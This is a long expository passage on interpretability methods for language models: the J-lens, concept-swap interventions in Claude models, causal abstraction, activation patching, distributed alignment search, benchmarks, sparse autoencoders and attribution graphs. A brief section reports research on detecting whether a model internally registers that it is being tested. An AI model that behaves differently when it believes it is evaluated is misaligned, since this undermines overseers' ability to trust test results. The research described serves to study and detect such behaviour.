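The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is the dot product of the activation with that word's row in $W_U J_\ell$. This row is the word's *J-lens vector*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the steepest direction: of all small steps of a given size, a step along it raises the word's score the most, on average over contexts. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer as the endpoint, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

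#### Why average over contexts

An activation that represents France has different effects in different sentences. After "The capital of", it makes "Paris" more likely. In a sentence about what people there speak, it makes "French" more likely. Suppose strengthening it raises the score of "France" by 1 in every context, because the text might name the country at some point, and raises by 3 the score of one other word, which differs from context to context. In any single context, the other word's score rises more. Over ten contexts, the average increase is 1 for "France" and 0.3 for each of the ten other words.

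The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the method averages Jacobians. A single Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its use of the concept in the current prompt. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method.

In practice, the J-lens doesn't need many prompts. It beat the other two lenses with only ten, and Nanda calls the results with a single prompt "pretty respectable". This is consistent with the explanation, because even one prompt averages over many local contexts. A prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and an equal or later position.

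Averaging can also hide a variable that every answer depends on. Suppose the output is $y = c \cdot a$, where $a$ is in the activation and $c$ comes from another word in the prompt. The slope with respect to $a$ is $c$. If $c$ is 1 in half of the prompts and −1 in the other half, the average slope is zero, and the J-lens cannot read $a$.

#### Why slopes instead of a fit

In the two-number network from the first section, whose output is $y = a$, a fitted map can read $b$ if the two numbers are always equal in the data. The slopes of the output are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ regardless of the data, because changing $b$ doesn't affect the output.

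Nanda gives roughly this explanation for why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to what the model will compute later. When a model represents Mars in a question about colour, "red" tends to follow, so a fitted map learns to go from Mars to red. A tiny change to the activation is too small to trigger the further processing that would turn Mars into red, so its effect should mostly reflect what the activation already represents.

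But the J-lens then multiplies the *whole* activation by slopes that hold only for small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that this step is justified under certain conditions, because the average slope is then close to the best possible linear readout. The argument relies mainly on Stein's lemma, which implies that when a single number $x$ follows a bell curve, the average slope of any smooth function of $x$ equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line. For example, if $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and the output is $x^3$, both slopes are 3.

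The lemma fails for other distributions. If $x$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope of $x^3$ is still 3, but $x^3$ equals $x$, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Activations don't follow bell curves, and the final vector also depends on other positions in the text. So the mathematics explains why the J-lens could work, but only experiments can show how well it works on a given model.

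#### How the three lenses compare

On the Mars prompt, the J-lens's top words were "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that did not appear in the prompt and was not the next word. They checked how high the concept ranked in each lens's list at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and larger on arithmetic, poetry and prompts in other languages. All the concepts were single tokens, which suits methods that can only list single tokens.

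Much of this lead seems to come from counting later positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but likely to appear a few words later. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens in these tests.

The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the aim is to find the steps before the output. The J-lens's readings were also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

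### Swapping one word for another

The J-lens vectors can also be used to write into an activation. To replace a source word $s$ with a target word $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h \qquad\qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The matrix $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Applying it to $h$ gives $c$, the amounts of the two word vectors whose combination is closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps these amounts.

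For instance, let "spider" have the vector (1, 0, 0), "ant" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be (3.3, 0.4, 2). This is 3 parts "spider" plus 0.5 parts "ant" plus (0, 0, 2), so $c = (3, 0.5)$. Exchanging the amounts gives $\sigma(c) - c = (-2.5, 2.5)$, and the activation becomes

$$(3.3,\ 0.4,\ 2) - 2.5\,(1,\ 0,\ 0) + 2.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) = (2.3,\ 2.4,\ 2)$$

The third number stays at 2 because both word vectors are zero there. The pseudoinverse matters because the two vectors overlap. A plain dot product of the activation with "ant" would give 2.3, mostly from the activation's "spider" component.

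The spider example from the first section used this swap. The researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" at every position in the text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer for how many legs the web-spinning animal has from "8" to "6". They never inserted the number 6, so the later layers must have computed it, or looked it up, from the altered activations.

Questions like this are called *two-hop* because they require one fact (spiders spin webs) to reach another (spiders have eight legs). The 70 percent success rate on Sonnet 4.5 comes from fifty such questions, with the original concept swapped for a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success if it moved the answer matching the new concept to first place. The rate was also 70 percent on Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit and tuned lenses succeeded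 substantially less often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes those two lenses as largely useless for interventions, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

#### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

The swap could also succeed without a second step in the model. The vector for "ant" might overlap with the vector for "6", in which case swapping in "ant" would also add some of the answer.

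Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping "spider" for "ant" with swapping "8" for "6", the number of legs, at different depths in the network. If the first swap worked only by inserting the answer, both should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This fits a model that uses the animal first and gets to the number afterwards.

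Nanda considers a subtler version of the worry, in which the vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then name the capital of the country that makes champagne without an intermediate step, by working out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and adding them. If so, swapping the country (the intermediate) and swapping the capital (the answer) should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda finds this explanation unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate was much more effective in the middle layers.

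#### One direction, several questions

If "France" is a variable that many parts of the model read, the same swap should change the answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time.

Across a broader set of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the right answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never worked. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the activation, so there was little to exchange. The model may represent small numbers through something other than the words for them.

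Some swaps also change what a model writes before it reaches the swapped word. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." With "fight" swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" makes sense only if the planned ending affects the words that lead up to it.

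### Intermediate results in order

Arithmetic makes a clean test because the steps have a known order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, and 42 + 7 = 49.

The model had not written down any of the three numbers. All three were absent from the J-lens's readings in the first third of the network, then rose together for a while. The number 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

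The order could be an artifact of the lens, so the researchers checked it without one. They averaged the activations over many prompts where the first sum was 21 and over many where it was another number, then added the difference between the two averages to the activation at a single layer. Doing this around layer 71 changed the answer accordingly, but doing it much earlier or later had no effect. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda considers this agreement with the lens important corroboration, but he notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, which can make the transitions look sharper than they are.

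Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 gave a further check, on the role of each number:

| Swap | Implied calculation | Answer that became more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two rows are the most informative because the researchers inserted the same number, 63, in both, and the result depended on which number it replaced. If inserting 63 only pushed the model towards outputting certain numbers, the results should have been similar. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen somewhere these vectors don't reach.

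### Replications on open models

All of the results on Claude come from the company that makes it, and outsiders cannot inspect its activations. They can try the method on models with public weights, and it takes little enough computation that many have. It needs one backward pass (the procedure that computes slopes) per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. The code repository *JLence* contains a version written from scratch that runs four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on a laptop. Its slopes were within about 1 to 2 percent of those measured directly by nudging the activations. *jspace lenses* provides finished matrices for five open models.

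These projects show that the matrix is easy to compute, but not that its readings mean the same thing in every model. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested this on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from 25 prompts. The tests with other languages and misspelled words replicated, both for reading concepts and for swapping them, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not. Nanda says this could be due to the model's weaker abilities or to mistakes by his team.

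Their two-hop result fits the original account least well. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. That's plausible, but it means the evidence for a separate intermediate step in two-hop questions comes only from the Claude models. He still considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory that the J-lens partly reads.

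The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also looks smaller in other studies. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for words that the model had suppressed. In the layers between 61 and 94 percent of depth, the J-lens found them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. The J-lens led by two or three prompts in each of the other parts of the network. At one position in a question about the Mona Lisa, it listed rival painters at 16 percent of depth, where the logit lens showed nothing related, but from 64 percent onwards the two lenses' outputs were almost indistinguishable. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports no success with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how the structure they found scales with model size.

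Some follow-up work tries to improve the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes a modified version based on its analysis of where the approximation fails. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

The lens can also list only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each hold a whole phrase. Nanda's team noticed that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen read ambiguous text, such as a sentence that looks like prose until an unexpected line break suggests a poem. They have preliminary evidence that these tokens help the model interpret the text. An English-centred model could represent the same thing without a single token for the lens to list.

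Even when suitable words exist, researchers have to choose which ones count as evidence. To measure whether a model represents that it is being tested, Gurnee and colleagues proposed scoring how strongly the J-lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.6, this score tended to agree with another readout method, separating positions that method had flagged from ones it hadn't with an AUC of 0.853. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

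*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared Anthropic's readout with whether a model emitted a particular marker. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to chance. Using a longer list of words with the same lens raised the median to 0.717, although the AUC on one benchmark was still only 0.516.

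## The case for intervening before calling something a variable

Some researchers would not call a quantity found by a probe or lens a variable until someone has stated what it does in the network, changed it, and checked that the behaviour changes as predicted. The J-lens experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" meets this requirement, because Claude's answer changed to an ant's number of legs. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their collaborators have built a formal theory, *causal abstraction*, around the requirement. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner defend the requirement on more general grounds.

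Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to reading ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. In their view, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about it, influences the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent it. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

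The second condition relies on an account of causation from philosophy of science, in which X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays the same. Biologists apply this idea when they disable a gene and see what goes wrong. The idea suits neural networks unusually well because a researcher can set any number in a network to any value and rerun the same input.

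One of their examples concerns BERT, an older language model from Google, and sentences like "The keys that the man holds are here". Choosing "are" over "is" requires matching the verb to "keys" and ignoring the clause in between. If BERT uses the clause's boundaries to do this, then making its activations encode that the verb is inside the clause should cause more mistakes, and making them encode that it is outside should cause fewer. The experimenters made both predictions before changing the activations, so the result could have contradicted them.

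Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they can trace every operation. But a list of multiplications doesn't answer questions like "Is it safe to deploy?", an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. Causal abstraction therefore looks for a much smaller causal model, with variables that people understand, and uses experiments to test whether the network behaves like it.

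### Activation patching in two directions

*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Researchers save the activations from the France run, start the Germany run, and overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that helps produce the answer.

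Here, the France prompt is the clean one and the Germany prompt is the corrupted one. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring back "Paris". *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the choice between them a crucial step, because they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

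Suppose two components, A and B, both carry "France" in the clean run and "Germany" in the corrupted run. What happens when researchers patch A depends on how the later layers combine them:

| The model answers "Paris" if | Corrupted A in the clean run | Clean A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B carries "France" | Still "Paris" | "Paris" returns |
| A and B both carry "France" | "Paris" is lost | Still no "Paris" |

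In the first row, noising makes A look useless because B is enough by itself. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that noising tends to miss important neurons in a model with redundancy. In the second row, denoising misses A.

A patch usually has only a partial effect, so researchers often measure the gap between the scores of the two answers. If "Paris" leads "Berlin" by 4 in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run, a patch that puts "Paris" ahead by 1 has restored 3 points, half of the 6-point difference between the runs.

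### Adding three numbers

Patching a whole component shows that something in it matters, but not what. To identify what matters, the experimenter needs a hypothesis that predicts a particular answer.

A network that adds $x + y + z$ might first compute $S = x + y$, store it, and add $z$ later. We can test this hypothesis with a *base* input, 1 + 2 + 5, and a *source* input, 4 + 3 + 6, for which the network outputs 8 and 13. An *interchange intervention* reruns the base input but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds $S$ with its value from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then add the source's 7 to the base's 5 and output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

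Other hypotheses about the same part of the activation predict other outputs:

| What the replaced part holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| $z$ alone | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| All three numbers | 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 |

To see what can go wrong, suppose the network's activation consists of two numbers, $h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8z$ and $h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6z$, and its output is $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $S + z$. The base input gives the activation (−2.2, 5.4), and the source gives (−0.6, 9.2).

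Replacing only the first number gives an output of 7.68. Replacing only the second gives 13.32, and replacing both gives 13. None of these is 12, so an experimenter who tried only individual numbers would conclude that the network doesn't store $S$. But it does, along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with that direction is 3 for the base and 7 for the source, so the right intervention adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation:

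$$(-2.2,\ 5.4) + (2.4,\ 3.2) = (0.2,\ 8.6)$$

The output is now $-0.2 \cdot 0.2 + 1.4 \cdot 8.6 = 12$, as predicted. The inserted 7 is also wrong for this input, since 1 + 2 is 3, but the network still computes with it. This bears on Millière and Buckner's third condition, that a representation can be wrong.

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the intervention on many pairs. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the network and the hypothesis give the same output:

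$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the outputs match after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

A small model $H$ is a *causal abstraction* of a network $N$ if they match under every intervention, not just the sampled ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as

$$\tau(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

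Here $I \leftarrow i$ means setting part $I$ of the network to the value $i$, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into those of the small model. In the example, $\tau$ turns the activation (0.2, 8.6) into $S = 7$. On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result; on the right, we translate first and then intervene on the small model, and both must give the same result. Trained networks rarely achieve this exactly, so researchers use IIA to measure how close they come.

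### Learning where a variable is

In the example, the direction was known in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds the direction by trial and correction. For an activation of two numbers, this means choosing an angle. A direction at 0 degrees replaces only the first number and gives 7.68. A direction at 45 degrees gives 11.24, and one at about 53 degrees gives the target value of exactly 12.

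A direction at about 112 degrees also gives 12 on this pair. On another pair with the same base and the source 4 + 3 + 5, this direction gives about 10.8, while the correct one still gives 12. DAS therefore needs many pairs to avoid finding a wrong direction.

With hundreds of dimensions, DAS learns a rotation matrix $R$ and computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P\,R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

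The matrix $P$ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable, and $1 - P$ keeps the rest. In the example, rotating turns the source activation into (7, 6) and the base into (3, 5). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (7, 5), and rotating back gives (0.2, 8.6). Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs match the hypothesis as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too.

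Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. It should say "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only one does. The natural hypothesis has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair does. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this hypothesis in the first layer. A search over ways to assign whole neurons to the two variables reached only 0.60 at best, and the assignment closest to the rotation DAS learned reached 0.73. The network answered every question correctly, so the low scores came from assigning the variables to whole neurons.

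A rival hypothesis, that the first layer stores the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5, which is chance. This is important because a method that could confirm any hypothesis would be useless. But all of these scores come from the data used to train the rotation, and they are the best of three attempts. DAS could also raise its score on an untrained network when the network's hidden layer was far larger than its input. (How much freedom such a search should have is a problem of its own, which a later section takes up.)

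### When one variable is really two

A network could also pass the test for $S$ without computing $x + y$. If it stored $x$ and $y$ side by side and added everything at the end, replacing both with their values from the source would still change the output from 8 to 12.

Geiger and colleagues found something like this in a version of BERT they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. Their hypothesis had one variable for whether the word that differs in the first sentence ("taxi") implies its counterpart in the second ("car"), and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the judgment. The hypothesis reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9.

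They then applied a second rotation inside the part that held the "implies" variable, to see if it contained the identities of the two words. It did, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the apparent abstract relation was mostly a record of the two words. The same check on the equality network gave 0.51, so that network seems to store only whether the objects match, without their identities.

(The paper lists the same nine scores for the search over neurons in both experiments. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison with neurons is more trustworthy for the equality network, where the text confirms the 0.60.)

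In the three-number example, the check would be to replace $x$ alone and see if the output becomes 11. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies nearly the same task in a real language model. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then used 256-dimensional subspaces to test whether it stores $x + y$, $y + z$ or $x + z$. All three hypotheses reached intermediate accuracy in layers 5 to 11, and the scores changed gradually between layers. The model doesn't appear to compute one partial sum and then add the third number. The paper combines several causal models into one that fits the data better but is less simple than the original hypothesis.

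### Which methods locate known variables

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and models. For variables that a model could plausibly use, it scores each method by the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the part of the activation that the method selects.

One of the variables is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The base, 17 + 25, carries a 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and the source, 30 + 47, carries nothing. Inserting the source's carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the tens digit no longer includes the carried 1.

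Besides DAS, they tried replacing the whole activation, and learning which individual neurons or which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to replace. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, in each method's best layer:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
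| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Carried 1 | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Replacing the whole activation does badly on cities because each variable has to change without affecting the others. Replacing Paris's continent should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language.

DAS's lead is not surprising, because it uses the hypothesis to build its features, while the other methods choose from candidates made without it. It is more interesting that SAE features did no better than plain neurons, because researchers train SAEs to find better units than neurons. On the carried 1 in Gemma-2 2B, selected neurons scored 43 and DAS scored 35, so Mueller and colleagues' statement that DAS "consistently achieves the best results" isn't quite true. However, they consider all of the Gemma scores for this variable to be at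 chance.

None of the methods found much evidence of a variable for the carried 1, even in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or that they store it in a form that isn't a direction. The first explanation would fit the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which indicated that the model combined a rough estimate with a remembered last digit.

A public competition later that year invited better methods. A single team entered this part, with two versions of DAS that add a nonlinear step (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The best-layer score for a city's country in Llama rose from 64 to 79, while the score for the carried 1 stayed at 65. Arad and colleagues caution that a method this flexible could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.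 The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which eases that concern a little.

### Someone has to propose the variable

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for where the network implements it. DAS automates only the search, so if nobody thinks of the right variable, DAS can at best find something correlated with it.

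Research on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how much the choice of variables matters. The first researchers to study it tried to read each square as black, white or empty, and needed a nonlinear probe to do so. A follow-up study by Neel Nanda and others instead described each square as belonging to the current player, to the opponent, or to neither. Simple linear probes then worked well, and pushing a square's representation from "empty" towards "current player" changed which moves the model predicted. According to Millière and Buckner, the first team had already changed the model's moves by intervening, so their success didn't show that they had found the best description.

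Defenders of probes and lenses can reply that these methods are a good source of hypotheses. The J-lens reading of 21, then 42, then 49 suggested where to intervene and in what order. Proposing a variable in advance also lets researchers find out that they are wrong. Millière and Buckner doubt that probing can provide strong enough evidence to rule out false hypotheses, but the failed search for a carried 1 is at least some evidence against the hypothesis that the network uses one.

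### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention might change the output only because it creates a state that the later layers never received in training. This risk is especially high when a component is set to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, offers this option for when there is no second input to copy from, but describes it as outside the model's normal range by construction.

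Interchange interventions are safer because the inserted values come from a real run. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that prefer them for this reason. But combining those values with the rest of the activation can still produce something new. In the adding example, the activation (0.2, 8.6) came from neither input, but it is harmless because the network would produce it for 3 + 4 + 5. Suppose the network also stored whether the total exceeds 10. After the intervention, the activation would contain $S = 7$, $z = 5$ and "the total is at most 10", a combination no input can produce. If the output then isn't 12, the hypothesis about $S$ may still be right.

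Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing sources that resemble the base. For the base 17 + 75, the benchmark includes the source 11 + 71, which has no carried 1 but keeps both tens digits. Researchers can also run the same intervention on a network with random weights. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers combined activations from two stories, each about emptying a different beaker. The model's continuations were then consistent with both beakers being empty more often than with either story's activations alone. The same procedure failed on a transformer with random weights, so the intervention alone could not have produced the effect.

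### Parts that compensate for each other

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. For example, if a component normally adds 3 to the right word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1, the rest of the network has made up the other 2. Surprisingly, this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

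*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in Pythia-1B, across a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete, but it occurred even in the last layer, where only the final rescaling before the model scores the words can compensate.

Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a component is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner cite many studies in which researchers disabled attention heads, saw little effect on performance, and judged the heads redundant. Some of those heads may have a function that other heads take over when they are disabled, as one half of the mouse's motor area took over for the other.

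Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also tests how well methods find the connections that a model needs to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The score measures how far the behaviour of the selected connections differs from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match. Patching each connection separately scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where a faster approximation scored 0.02. The slower method may have done worse on Qwen-2.5 because they ran it on fewer examples, or because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

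Intervening on several components at once helps, and so does measuring a component's direct contribution to the scores. Replacing a variable in the residual stream avoids part of the problem, because it changes what all later layers read at that position. Self-repair also mostly hides effects rather than creating them, so if inserting $S = 7$ consistently makes the output 12 across pairs, compensation elsewhere doesn't explain the result.

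### Results for the inputs tested

The definition of causal abstraction covers every input and every intervention. If the input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, few enough to test them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so its IIA describes only the pairs that were sampled.

The choice of sample can favour the hypothesis. If $z$ were the same in every base and source, replacing the whole activation would give the output that the hypothesis about $S$ predicts, even if the network did not store $S$ separately. Mueller and colleagues also discard every example on which the model gets the base or the source wrong. This is reasonable when studying how a model succeeds, but the resulting variables may not explain its mistakes, which are often what a safety researcher cares about.

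A fair reply is that every experiment has this limit, and interventions at least make the claim precise. A single pair of inputs that gives the wrong output refutes the claim that a small model is an exact abstraction, and new inputs can test the claim that it is an approximate one. Mueller and colleagues keep part of their test data private and include names that don't appear in the training examples. This catches a method that has only learned the training names, but it can't rule out that the variable has a different role in another task, as "Spanish" did in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

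## The case for decomposing the whole network into features

Researchers can test a variable by intervention only if they have already thought of it. The most ambitious view in the field is that they can avoid this limit by breaking an entire network into parts that people understand and mapping the connections between them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

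*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as breaking networks "into components that are more easily understood than the whole". An activation with thousands of numbers can take far more values than anyone could study, but if it is a sum of separate concepts, people can study the concepts one at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that reverse engineering a network depends on some property of this kind.

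Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the startup Goodfire, thinks the whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he compares the work to a jigsaw, where each piece placed limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He expects a concept like deception to consist of many smaller parts, which a direct search for "deception" would blur together. A complete inventory of features would also help rule out other problems in the model, which a probe for deception can't do.

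### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons looked like the natural parts to start with, but many of them responded to things that seemed unrelated. If superposition is the reason, someone has to separate the overlapping concepts, and a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to do this. It is a small network with a dictionary of features, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. For an activation $h$, it computes a strength for every feature and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

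$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be switched off at any moment. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + \dots)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using features, and $\lambda$ sets how high it is. Without the charge, the SAE could rebuild every activation from an arbitrary mixture of hundreds of features, none of which would need to mean anything. (The directions have to keep a fixed length, or the SAE could avoid the charge by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.)

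The sparsity penalty distorts the result a little even when the dictionary is perfect. If one feature is active with a true strength of 1, assigning it strength $f$ gives a loss of $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE assigns it 0.9. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

Once the SAE is trained, people or language models label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Nobody has to choose in advance which concepts to look for. Bricken and colleagues extracted many features this way from a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of the true features to compare the SAE's features with, so it is hard to say how well the method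 works.

### Attribution graphs

A *transcoder* represents the network's computation more directly than an SAE does. It has the same design, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each feature stands for a small step of computation that reads some directions and writes others.

Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic used transcoders in 2025 to build *attribution graphs*, such as the one that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The procedure goes roughly like this:

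1. Run the model on a prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with a transcoder. The result is a *replacement model*, made of features instead of neurons.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's output, add the difference back as a fixed vector, the *error term*. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original's output.
4. Hold the attention weights at their values from the original run, along with the rescaling that each layer applies. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear.
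5. Calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer, and remove the weak connections.
6. Label and group what remains, then change some of the features in the real model to see if the predicted effects occur.

Because of step 4, the fifth step is simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature for "eight" reads the residual stream along the direction (0.8, 0.5). On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, two earlier features and an error term have written to the stream:

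| Source | What it wrote | Contribution to "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| "spider", strength 2 | 2 × (1, 0) | 1.6 |
| "legs", strength 1 | 1 × (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Error term | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |

The total is 2.6, of which 62 percent comes from "spider" and 19 percent from the error term, a vector that nobody has broken into concepts. The graph therefore explains about four fifths of why "eight" is active.

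The error terms also mean that a correct output is no evidence that the graph is good. A transcoder that always output zero would still produce the right answer after step 3, because the error terms would supply the whole output. Researchers therefore report a *replacement score*, the share of the influence from prompt to answer that passes through features rather than error terms.

### Why attention stays unexplained

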